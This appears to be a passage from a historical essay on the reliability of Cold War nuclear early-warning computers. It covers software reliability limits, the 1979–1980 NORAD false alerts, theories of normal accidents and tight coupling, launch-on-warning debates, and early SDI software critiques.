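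Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through the problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They classed a failure rate below 1 in 10 million an hour as "ultrareliable", and 1 in 10,000 a year falls within that range. Their main example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Ten copies tested together would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten.

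Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

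Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, the hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Measuring how often they fail together would take engineers as long as testing a single program would have.

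There were already reasons to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Leveson and a colleague, John Knight, tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggested, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams are likely to make mistakes on the same ones.

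Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a Bayesian method, which treats probability as a degree of belief that is revised with evidence. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run without failure for a time s, the probability that it will run without failure for a further time t is s/(s + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours or already have strong reasons for confidence.

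A developer's good record gives some reason for confidence, but not enough. After ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fail, far above one in a billion. More debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the largest faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed from tests of a command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures required testing for 22 times that long, and reaching 1,054 units required testing for 70 times that long.

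These results do not apply equally to every program. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion goal. A warning system is partly like this, because it very rarely has to recognize a real attack and engineers can simulate thousands of attacks, though only ones they have imagined. But the same computers must also avoid reporting false attacks during every hour of ordinary operation, and testing for that cannot be shortened to a comparable degree.

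Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that faster computers had since made it possible to simulate very extensive testing, but that doubts about the test equipment, including its ability to recognize correct answers, then limited confidence. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can claim a failure probability below some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

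*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while recognizing how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. The mathematics strengthens Borning's case, although most of it appeared after his article and concerned aircraft and industrial plants, which, unlike warning systems, operate in their intended conditions every day.

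### From "cannot be shown" to "should not be relied on"

A warning system may be reliable enough even if nobody can show that it is. To argue from this lack of evidence that we should not rely on the system, we also need a premise about who should bear the burden of proof. Borning's premise was that a possible cause of nuclear war must meet the highest standard of all, which is a reasonable moral judgment about risk but not a finding of computer science. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when engineers cannot validate a requirement, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They thought that accepting a less strict requirement should be a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

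Whether a warning computer is reliable enough also depends on what it is relied on to do. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft on a warning from NORAD's computers requires only a modest claim, because the crews can stand down again, but firing missiles requires a far stronger one. Borning accepted that nuclear forces could not do without computers in the 1980s, and he argued chiefly against policies, above all launch on warning, that turned a computer error into an irreversible act.

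British nuclear power regulators faced a similar difficulty. Their guidelines did not allow a plant's safety case to assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to obtain the rest of the required safety from separate protective systems. By analogy, a country that cannot show its warning computers to be almost perfect could adopt a policy under which a false warning would not lead to a launch.

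Richard Garwin, who supported launch on warning, calculated the risk that electrical noise would imitate the coded order to fire. He found that even with 1,000 random signals a minute, this risk would shorten the average life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading", because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Garwin's system would also have fired on infrared satellite data alone, without confirmation by radar. He proposed to launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by command, but the Soviet Union might see them coming and retaliate before anyone decided whether to arm them.

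The comparison with riding out an attack is less favorable to Borning's case. He said himself that a country doing so must rely on computers and communications that still work after nuclear explosions, and that nobody can test those under realistic conditions either. He described how a high-altitude explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can cripple electronics, and noted that a 1962 test in the Pacific had put out streetlights 800 miles away in Hawaii. He also discussed a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, that the United States wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before retaliating. Waiting would remove the pressure to act on a doubtful warning, but Borning acknowledged the question of whether the command system would survive that long.

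So the inability to test a system is not by itself a reason to wait rather than launch on warning. The case for waiting depends on the consequences of each failure. Under launch on warning, a failed warning system can start a war when no attack has taken place. A command system that fails after a real attack can prevent or disrupt retaliation, but the war has already begun. A supporter of launch on warning could reply that the prospect of failed retaliation might encourage an attack. Settling that would require knowing how likely a Soviet attack was and how much the threat to launch on warning reduced that likelihood, and neither Borning nor the reliability researchers could estimate those quantities.

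Smith thought that requiring a person to decide in seconds whether "to annihilate Europe" should make readers as uneasy as giving the decision to a machine, because people also reason from incomplete models. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

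## The case that linked alerts can magnify a small error

Borning and Smith asked whether a warning system could fail, while the political scientist Paul Bracken was more concerned with what might happen after a failure. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he argued that American and Soviet forces had become so closely linked that a small disturbance in one place could spread through both. He restated the argument in a 1988 essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*.

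The essay calls this link tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part of a system quickly forces changes in others, with little time to intervene. A conventional army is loosely coupled and can sacrifice one part to save the rest. Nuclear forces cannot do this because a single submarine near the coast might destroy much of the bomber force on the ground or kill the country's leaders. Commanders therefore have to manage every small threat in detail, which requires central direction, immediate warning and prearranged reactions. Bracken considered the shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years.

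Alerts in the two countries were also linked. Each side's satellites and listening posts watched the other's forces and could monitor its warning systems. If American commanders dispersed their bombers as a precaution, Soviet commanders might mistake this for preparation to attack and take their own precautions. Borning adopted this view of the two arsenals as one interacting system. Peter Hayes, in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, later wrote of a "meta-system" of nuclear command systems.

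Bracken's historical model was the outbreak of war in 1914. In his account, the European powers mobilized after the assassination at Sarajevo under plans they had made years before, and each mobilization set off others. These alerts could move the armies toward war but not back. He held that no single leader or event pushed Europe into war, and nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. An essay in The New York Review of Books that drew on his book noted that the plans of 1914 took two or three days to unfold, while those of the 1980s might take as little as twenty minutes.

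Historians disagree about whether leaders lost control in 1914. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that they understood mobilization meant war. If he was right, 1914 is weak evidence that alerts can start a war nobody chose, though it still shows how alerts cut short the time for diplomacy.

Bracken agreed with officials that a single failure in peacetime was very unlikely to cause a war, and less likely than 25 years earlier, because the system had so many checks. NORAD and other commands had dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. Bracken was worried about several errors close together during a crisis, with forces already on alert, because going on alert removes some of the checks that normally hold the forces back. The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, took a similar view in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). He called the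 June 1980 incident unimportant in itself, since the data did not resemble a plausible attack and the world was calm, but he thought a less obvious malfunction at a tenser time could cause more trouble.

Bracken's clearest example of the two forces interacting ended with both calming down. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft, partly to let the Soviets know it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon withdrew. Both sides were reacting to real movements, and neither had any other reason to expect war.

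### Four reports in November 1956

Bracken's example of errors combining during a crisis was the night of 5 November 1956. Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising, Britain and France were attacking Egypt, and Moscow had sent London and Paris a strong warning. American commanders then received reports that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, a hundred Soviet MiG-15s were over Syria, a British Canberra bomber had been shot down there, and a Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, President Eisenhower's staff secretary, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger the NATO operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

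In Bracken's account, all four reports had innocent explanations. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, the MiGs were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the Canberra had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports were unrelated, but people took them more seriously because they arrived together. Bracken expected later warning systems, which covered more of the world, to pick up more such coincidences.

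Borning retold the story and added a concern about data fusion, the use of software to merge data from many sensors into a single picture. Military designers wanted it because people could no longer merge the data fast enough. Such software would typically give no sign that it had reached the limits of what it could handle, and officers would have less time to check its results.

But Nicolle (2003), in *Canberra Down!*, found that Syrian pilots flying British-built Meteor fighters shot down the Canberra, and *The Shoot Down of WH799*, a squadron history, also treats the loss as a shoot-down. So one of the four reports was true, although the attackers were not Soviet. Nicolle dates the loss to 6 November. If it happened early that morning, it was still the night of the 5th in Washington, but otherwise the dates don't match. The explanation of the MiGs is also doubtful. That month, Time's *The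 Middle East the Threat of War* attributed the alarm to Egyptian planes that had fled to Damascus to escape British and French bombing, and said that it faded within hours.

*A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026) uses newly declassified records to reconstruct what nuclear forces did during the crisis. The Joint Chiefs recommended 13 measures to improve readiness, and Eisenhower approved all of them except moving the Strategic Air Command's tankers to forward bases. The warning sent to American commands on 6 November called for special vigilance but explicitly not for a general alert. The Air Force chief of staff told his commander in Europe to use "extreme caution" in his preparations to avoid alarming other countries. These men evidently understood the danger Bracken later described and tried to avoid it.

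Some of Maloney's evidence does support Bracken. The Joint Chiefs seem to have changed the American military posture suddenly on 7 November. The records do not make clear why, but one possible reason is a telephone call in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told Eisenhower that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. Over the following weeks, nuclear forces on both sides became more active. The tankers went forward after all from 14 November, more than 20 Soviet bombers flew far into the Arctic on the 19th and 20th, and the Americans prepared an Arctic operation with 72 B-47 bombers, half of them carrying nuclear weapons.

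Maloney reads much of this as deliberate signaling and thinks the nuclear forces played a part in resolving the crisis. The B-47 operation cannot have been only a response to the Soviet flights, because the Air Force had asked for clearance to cross Canada on 8 November. On this evidence, 1956 is a better example of governments using alerts to send messages over several weeks than of false reports driving escalation by themselves in one night.

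### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the way a system is built, even if they are rare. He expected them in systems that combine tight coupling with what he called interactive complexity, in which small failures in different parts can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.

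At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Their actions made sense given the information they had. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so its staff can usually take a week to sort out a mistake, which reactor operators cannot do.

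Perrow thinks adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail and another connection people have to understand. Builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added metal plates for safety. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safeguards can also hide small faults, or lead managers to think they can safely run a system harder.

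NORAD's filler messages fit the theory well, because they were a safeguard meant to test the lines, yet they carried the false reports of June 1980. In an earlier failure, in November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and could not tell whether an attack was the cause. Its B-52 crews started their engines. A bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, then radioed the warning radar station there and reported that there had been no attack. The main and backup lines were supposed to follow independent routes, but according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a peace group, they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

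Perrow also thought that people who run complex, tightly coupled systems face contradictory demands. They must be able to question what they see and improvise on the spot because the system is complex, but they must also obey central orders immediately because it is tightly coupled. In June 1980 the officers had to doubt their screens while the bomber crews had to respond as if the warning might be true. Both groups managed this, but the month was calm and the data were plainly inconsistent.

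### From a false alert to a real one

Critics feared that a false alert in one country might set off a real alert in the other. The alert of 3 June 1980 completed at least the first two of the five steps in this chain.

| Step | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| A computer falsely reports an attack | Happened |
| Commanders take steps to protect their forces | Happened: about 100 B-52 crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii |
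| The other side detects these steps | Unknown |
| The other side raises its own readiness | Pentagon officials saw no discernible rise |
| The first side detects that rise and takes it as confirmation | No evidence that it happened |

The last step would make the chain much harder to stop. Officers can clear up a false alarm by checking the display against the sensors. But if Soviet forces had begun to prepare, American sensors would have correctly detected the preparations, and finding the faulty chip would no longer have removed the reason for alarm.

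Borning thought it quite possible that the Soviet Union had observed some of the American preparations, which in his account also included a higher state of alert for missile crews and a notice to submarines. There was no visible Soviet response, perhaps because Soviet observers missed the alert, saw it and decided to wait, or reacted in ways that American intelligence could not detect. Only a decision to wait would be evidence that the combined system was stable. At a news conference soon afterwards, a reporter asked Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross about the danger of escalating responses. "I'm going to duck that question," he replied. At a later news conference, Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen could not promise that a future false alert would not cause a chain reaction.

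The two sides of the debate disagreed about how strongly one alert would provoke another, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose an American alert of size 1 provokes a Soviet response, which provokes a further American alert of size g. The next rounds add g², g³, and so on. If g is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until one country stops or has no further steps to take. In June 1980, g was apparently close to zero. Bracken and Borning believed that it would be much higher in a crisis, because officers would be slower to dismiss a warning and each country would be watching the other more closely. Nobody has measured g, and if Bracken and Borning were right, its value in a calm year is little guide to its value in a crisis.

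Bracken described the alerts as more tightly linked than the records show. He wrote that during the November 1979 alert, American missile and submarine bases "automatically switched to a higher level of alert." Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, which was still secret when Bracken wrote, contradicts this. Bracken also thought that if the 1980 accident had gone on a little longer, aides would have had to wake the president, and nearly a hundred B-52s would have taken off toward the Arctic. That is possible, but by then the officers had several reasons to disbelieve the warning, and more time would have given them more evidence that it was false.

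### Sagan's test of the two theories

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous work and seldom had serious accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, an electric utility and the crews of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, several people check the same settings before a plane lands, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. The researchers attributed the low accident rates to duplicate checks, authority for people on the spot, constant training and learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

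The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the high-reliability view against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war could not show which view was right, since Perrow also expected catastrophic accidents to be rare. Sagan looked for near misses and examined how the military had handled them. He thought nuclear forces should be a favorable case for the high-reliability view, because they had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident.

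He found several serious incidents during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

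Two days later an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis alert, took off from Alaska to protect it. The U-2 got home without a fight. Khrushchev later complained to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. This incident is much closer to the feared chain than anything known from June 1980, because one side made an error, the other detected it and responded, and the first side responded to that.

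On the morning of 28 October, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Another radar that should have checked the report was not operating. The station had not received the usual notice about passing satellites because the people who supplied it had other work during the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded at Tampa. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* follows Sagan's version wherever accounts differ, so lists like it do not independently confirm his findings.

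Perhaps Sagan's best case against redundancy came from Thule in 1968. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near the warning radar there so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or only a broken line. On 21 January the plane on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion at the base could have cut off the radar, triggered the sensors meant to detect a bomb, and destroyed the plane that was supposed to check them. NORAD might then have received the same signals it expected from a surprise attack. The same kind of patrol had resolved a false alarm in 1961, so the safeguard did work at times, but it also created a new way for several indicators to fail together.

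Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory much better. His cases show that supposedly separate safeguards were often connected, and that an alert could cause errors by giving people unfamiliar work and putting nuclear weapons on more aircraft. They also make it hard to treat the absence of an accidental war as proof that the safeguards worked as designed. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, some people had similarly taken the lack of a nuclear explosion in weapons accidents as evidence of safety.

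It is much less clear how close any of these incidents came to war. The interceptors at Volk Field were meant to defend American airspace, so their takeoff would not have threatened the Soviet Union. In Sagan's crisis cases, people noticed the error or waited, which a high-reliability theorist could count as a success. Sagan counted some of the same outcomes as luck, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the archives. He was also looking for failures, and nobody knows how many similar faults ended before anyone recorded them. Bennett, discussing how to assess the risk of nuclear use, thought such research was unlikely to produce clear numerical estimates but could help identify which paths to nuclear use deserve more attention.

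In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte objected that Sagan had presented the Berkeley research as a more optimistic theory than it was. The Berkeley group had described how some organizations achieved very good records, but had not claimed that following their example would prevent all accidents. This defense is fair, but it makes the research less useful to an official who wants to argue that good organization makes nuclear alerts safe.

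Perrow's theory is hard to refute because its supporters can explain a long period without a catastrophe by saying that catastrophes are rare. There is also no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so a critic may suspect that people classify a system as dangerous after it has had an accident.

Nancy Leveson and three colleagues argued in 2009 that both schools paid too much attention to redundancy and confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can be unsafe even when all its components are reliable. In June 1980 the lines to Omaha delivered the corrupted message promptly, and the bomber crews started their engines as they had been trained to do. More reliable lines or faster crews would not have made the alert safer. Leveson and her colleagues wanted designers to specify which interactions between people and machines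 must never occur and to build controls that prevent them.

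## The case that people and independent sensors contain computer errors

Officials believed that the people and sensors around the warning system's computers already provided such controls. On 13 June 1980, a week after the second alert of that month, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action. Three days later, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about the alerts. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Muskie answered that false signals would not create a danger of war because human judgment came between the computers and any decision.

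This argument allowed for unreliable computers. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Officers dealt with doubtful signals every day, and at each stage a person had to decide to go further. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers took only four signals as far as a Threat Assessment Conference.

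SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and Pave Paws, and neither the test scenario of 1979 nor the faulty circuit of 1980 could alter it. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June "the total system worked properly", since people had judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They also defended SAC for sending crews to their aircraft, because bombers would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. Taking off would not have committed the bombers to attack. Ashton Carter explained that they would fly north, wait, and return to base if they received no further order.

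The senators also wanted to preserve the safeguard of having NORAD judge whether the country was under attack while SAC controlled the bombers and missiles that would respond. Everyone they questioned agreed that the two jobs should stay separate, although hardly anyone had formally studied the matter.

Borning accepted much of this defense. He and most people who had reviewed the alerts thought the United States was "nowhere near to launching its missiles". He credited human judgment, procedures that left people time to notice a computer error, and the rule that a second kind of sensor had to confirm an attack. He thought both kinds were very unlikely to raise a false alert at the same time under normal circumstances. He disagreed with officials mainly about whether these safeguards would work in a crisis, or under a policy that left people less time.

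Some American officials were also uneasy. After the November 1979 alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Carter administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

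Shulman had some reason to worry, because accounts of the November alert tended to become more reassuring over time. Brown had told the president that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false. When Senator Hart visited a month after the alert, NORAD officers told him that they had seen a "very high probability" of error almost from the start. In 1985, *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the staff had recognized and corrected the error in three minutes, about half the time in Brown's account.

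The American safeguards also did not control how Soviet officers would handle an alert. Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning computers had failed in similar ways. An unnamed American defense official told reporters in 1980 that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

### The repairs and their effect

NORAD and the other command posts made changes that closely matched the known failures. The main changes appear in Hart and Goldwater's report, the GAO's audit and a Pentagon fact sheet from June 1980.

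| Weakness in 1979 and 1980 | Change |
|---|---|
| Programmers tested software on the live warning computers | A separate test facility, in partial use from 29 September 1980 |
| Corrupted messages could pass the error checks | A stronger check from one end of the line to the other, and programs that traced each message as the computers prepared it |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever a warning went out |
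| Filler messages looked like attack warnings with zeros in them | Filler messages in a different format, with no field for missile numbers |
| Warnings went out automatically | NORAD's commander had to release them |
| SAC's controller had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack | Under most conditions, he first compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors |
| Command posts had to call one another to compare displays | A telephone conference that stayed open continuously |

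The stronger error check was a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats a message as a long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division, and a different remainder reveals an error. This check stayed with the message all the way from the sending computer to the receiving one.

The government could also act quickly when it wanted to. Officials completed the approvals for the test facility in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

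In 1981 the GAO judged that these changes should prevent failures like those of November and June, but it expected other false indications of launches because nobody could build a system to cover every exception. Four years later Charles Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier alerts but that "false events have not stopped". His public statement did not give their number or cause. Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If he was right, the defenders could fairly claim that the system had become better at containing errors. The public evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from the new equipment rather than the new instructions to officers.

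Other weaknesses lasted longer. A commercial power failure could leave the warning computers without electricity for five or six minutes until a new power supply was ready, which Bowsher expected in November 1985. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts also processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, but about half the differences remained in 1985. This weakened one of the human checks. In June 1980 officers had distrusted the warning partly because displays at different posts showed different attacks, but such a disagreement was weaker evidence of a fault if the displays sometimes disagreed when everything was working.

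Officials and their critics also disagreed about the backup computers. In June 1981, the press report *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* said the Pentagon had called the GAO's criticism exaggerated and said that backups would protect the warning mission. Other government officials thought the backups were antiquated and feared that a real attack could go undetected for crucial minutes while the computers were down. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* reported that a House committee found the system dangerously obsolete in March 1982. The Pentagon promised new computers by 1987, but by the time Bowsher testified, it did not expect them before 1992.

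Bowsher also said that in 1979 and 1980 American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". He gave no example in public. Everything known about the alerts supports Hart and Goldwater's calmer judgment, since the forces took reversible precautions and then called them off.

### Carter's case for better command and control

Ashton Carter thought such weaknesses called for more spending on command and control, which received only about a tenth of the money for strategic forces. He wanted command posts that could survive an attack, communications that would work afterwards, and several kinds of sensor based on different physical principles.

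From the late 1980s, navigation satellites were to provide a new kind of evidence by detecting the light, X-rays and electromagnetic pulse of nuclear explosions. By comparing when the flash reached several satellites, analysts could locate each explosion to within a fraction of a kilometer. Carter expected missiles from Soviet submarines to explode on American territory 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate land-based missiles reached the American silos. A president deciding whether to launch the missiles in those silos would then know that real warheads had exploded. The detectors would be less useful if the first warheads killed the president or cut communications with the missiles, or if the attack did not begin with submarines.

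Carter used "launch under attack" for any launch of American missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them in their silos. He thought it would require near-perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders on hand when the attack came, and very fast communications. He did not think money could guarantee all of this. To illustrate, he described a limited nuclear exchange as a chain of eight events that all had to go as planned, and arbitrarily gave each a 10 percent chance of going wrong. The chance that all eight would go right is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. If better equipment and training cut the chance of failure at each step to 1 percent, the result would rise to about 92 percent. Improvements could therefore be well worth making and still leave a serious risk.

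Some observers feared that better command systems would make leaders think they could control a nuclear war. Carter thought this view was probably too extreme, though he admitted that no amount of effort could make nuclear war predictable. His proposals did not depend on launching quickly. He pointed out that missile submarines could retaliate without rapid communications or reliable warning, and he supported arms agreements to limit "hair trigger" weapons.

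### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin proposed a way to make a quick launch safer. He also called his plan launch under attack, but it was a form of launch on warning because the missiles would have been launched on satellite warning alone. The United States would switch the system on only if its missile submarines had become vulnerable. If redundant infrared satellites then detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman III missiles would be launched. The president or a successor would judge only whether a massive attack was really under way, since planners would have settled everything else in advance.

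Garwin argued that this plan carried no greater risk of accidental or unauthorized launch than the existing system. A missile would fire only on receiving a secret 20-digit code, and its warhead would need another code to arm. With 10²⁰ possible codes, even 1,000 random signals a minute from electrical noise would match a given code only about once in 190 billion years. Garwin expected less than one random signal a year.

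The calculation is sound, but it covers only the steps between the launch order and the missile. The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose earlier, between the sensors and the people who would give the order. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the code would be correct and the missiles would launch.

Garwin proposed launching the missiles unarmed to guard against a mistaken order. Their half-hour flight would give officers time to look for radar tracks or explosions before anyone armed the warheads. The United States would also launch only 50, so it would keep most of its land-based missiles if the warning was false. These safeguards are a better defense than his calculation because they allow for human and sensor error.

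But Soviet officers would have to judge the same 50 missiles. Their satellites and radars would both correctly detect missiles, so the cross-check that had exposed false alarms at NORAD would confirm an attack. The data would not show that the warheads were unarmed, and Soviet leaders might retaliate while the Americans still had time to correct their mistake.

Garwin was also willing to do without confirmation from radar, perhaps to save time. Several infrared satellites would protect against the failure of any one, but an unusual heat source or a flaw in their shared software might cause errors in all of them at once.

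### Blair's testimony and the time people need

American officials kept launch on warning available without announcing it as policy. General Ellis of SAC testified that the option was useful because an enemy could never be sure the United States would not use it. In May 1983 General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the Soviet Union had no assurance that the United States would ride out an attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), President Reagan's guidance for nuclear planning included launch on warning to keep Moscow "uncertain". On this view, the threat could deter an attack even if no president intended to carry it out.

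Blair told Congress that launch on warning had become much more than a threat. Whatever officials declared, he testified, "we are operationally geared for launch on warning", because they had little confidence that the forces could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He probably said this at the same hearing as Bowsher, printed as the House Committee on Government Operations' *Our nation's nuclear warning system* (1986). Blair conceded that the warning system was "fairly fault tolerant", but he did not think it was tolerant enough to justify this reliance on it.

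Officials could reply that being ready to launch did not oblige a president to launch, and that nothing in 1979 or 1980 had come near such a decision. But the human safeguards worked partly by letting people wait, while the forces, if Blair was right, worked best when leaders decided quickly. In June 1980 an officer who was unsure could keep the crews in their aircraft and go on checking, but under launch on warning the same delay could mean losing the missiles.

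Robert Gates later wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. On 3 June, officers recognized the error within about three minutes and did not need a complete explanation to advise against a launch, although the conference took 32 minutes to finish, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile needed to arrive. The data were plainly wrong that night, but a more plausible error could have taken longer to dismiss, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within 10 minutes.

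Borning expected that a country adopting launch on warning would activate it only during a crisis. He took this as an admission that leaders did not fully trust the warning system, even though they would be relying on it when they most needed caution. William Odom, who was working in the White House in 1979, similarly argued that year against launching Minuteman missiles quickly on electronic warnings because he did not think the warning systems were good enough.

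A person in the chain of decision is also a weak safeguard if they simply follow the computer. The computer scientist Nathaniel Borenstein raised this problem at a 1987 NATO workshop in Bavaria, which he described in *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989). He argued that if people always pressed the button when a computer advised it, the result would be almost the same as letting the computer fire the missiles. Laurie Wing, a retired British air commodore, told him that most senior officers were deeply skeptical of their command computers and reluctant to rely on them in crucial situations. Borenstein thought this sensible, given how hard the systems were to use. But NATO had invited him to help make them easier to use, and he feared that officers would then come to depend on the computer's advice. The workshop was also considering whether to train people with simulated battles on the live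 command computers. In 1979, a simulated attack running on a live computer had caused American fighters to take off.

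## The case against Strategic Defense Initiative software

In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized that the warnings were false because they had time to compare displays and telephone one another. The missile defense that President Reagan proposed in March 1983 would have left them much less time. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which meant finding and attacking thousands of missiles within minutes of their launch. Computers would have had to direct most of this, and in 1985 several computer scientists began to argue that nobody could trust the software.

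### What battle management software had to do

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas listed the tasks the software would have to perform. It would have to warn of an attack, work out its source and likely targets, and calculate the path of each missile. It would also have to assign sensors and weapons to targets, tell warheads from decoys, control each weapon, and judge whether the weapon had destroyed its target. NORAD's computers already did some of the early tasks, but people decided what to do about the results.

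A missile is easiest to attack in the boost phase, while its motor is still burning. Infrared sensors can easily detect the flame, and all the warheads are still together. Afterwards the missile can release several warheads and many decoys, and in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A defense would have had about 90 seconds to act in the boost phase.

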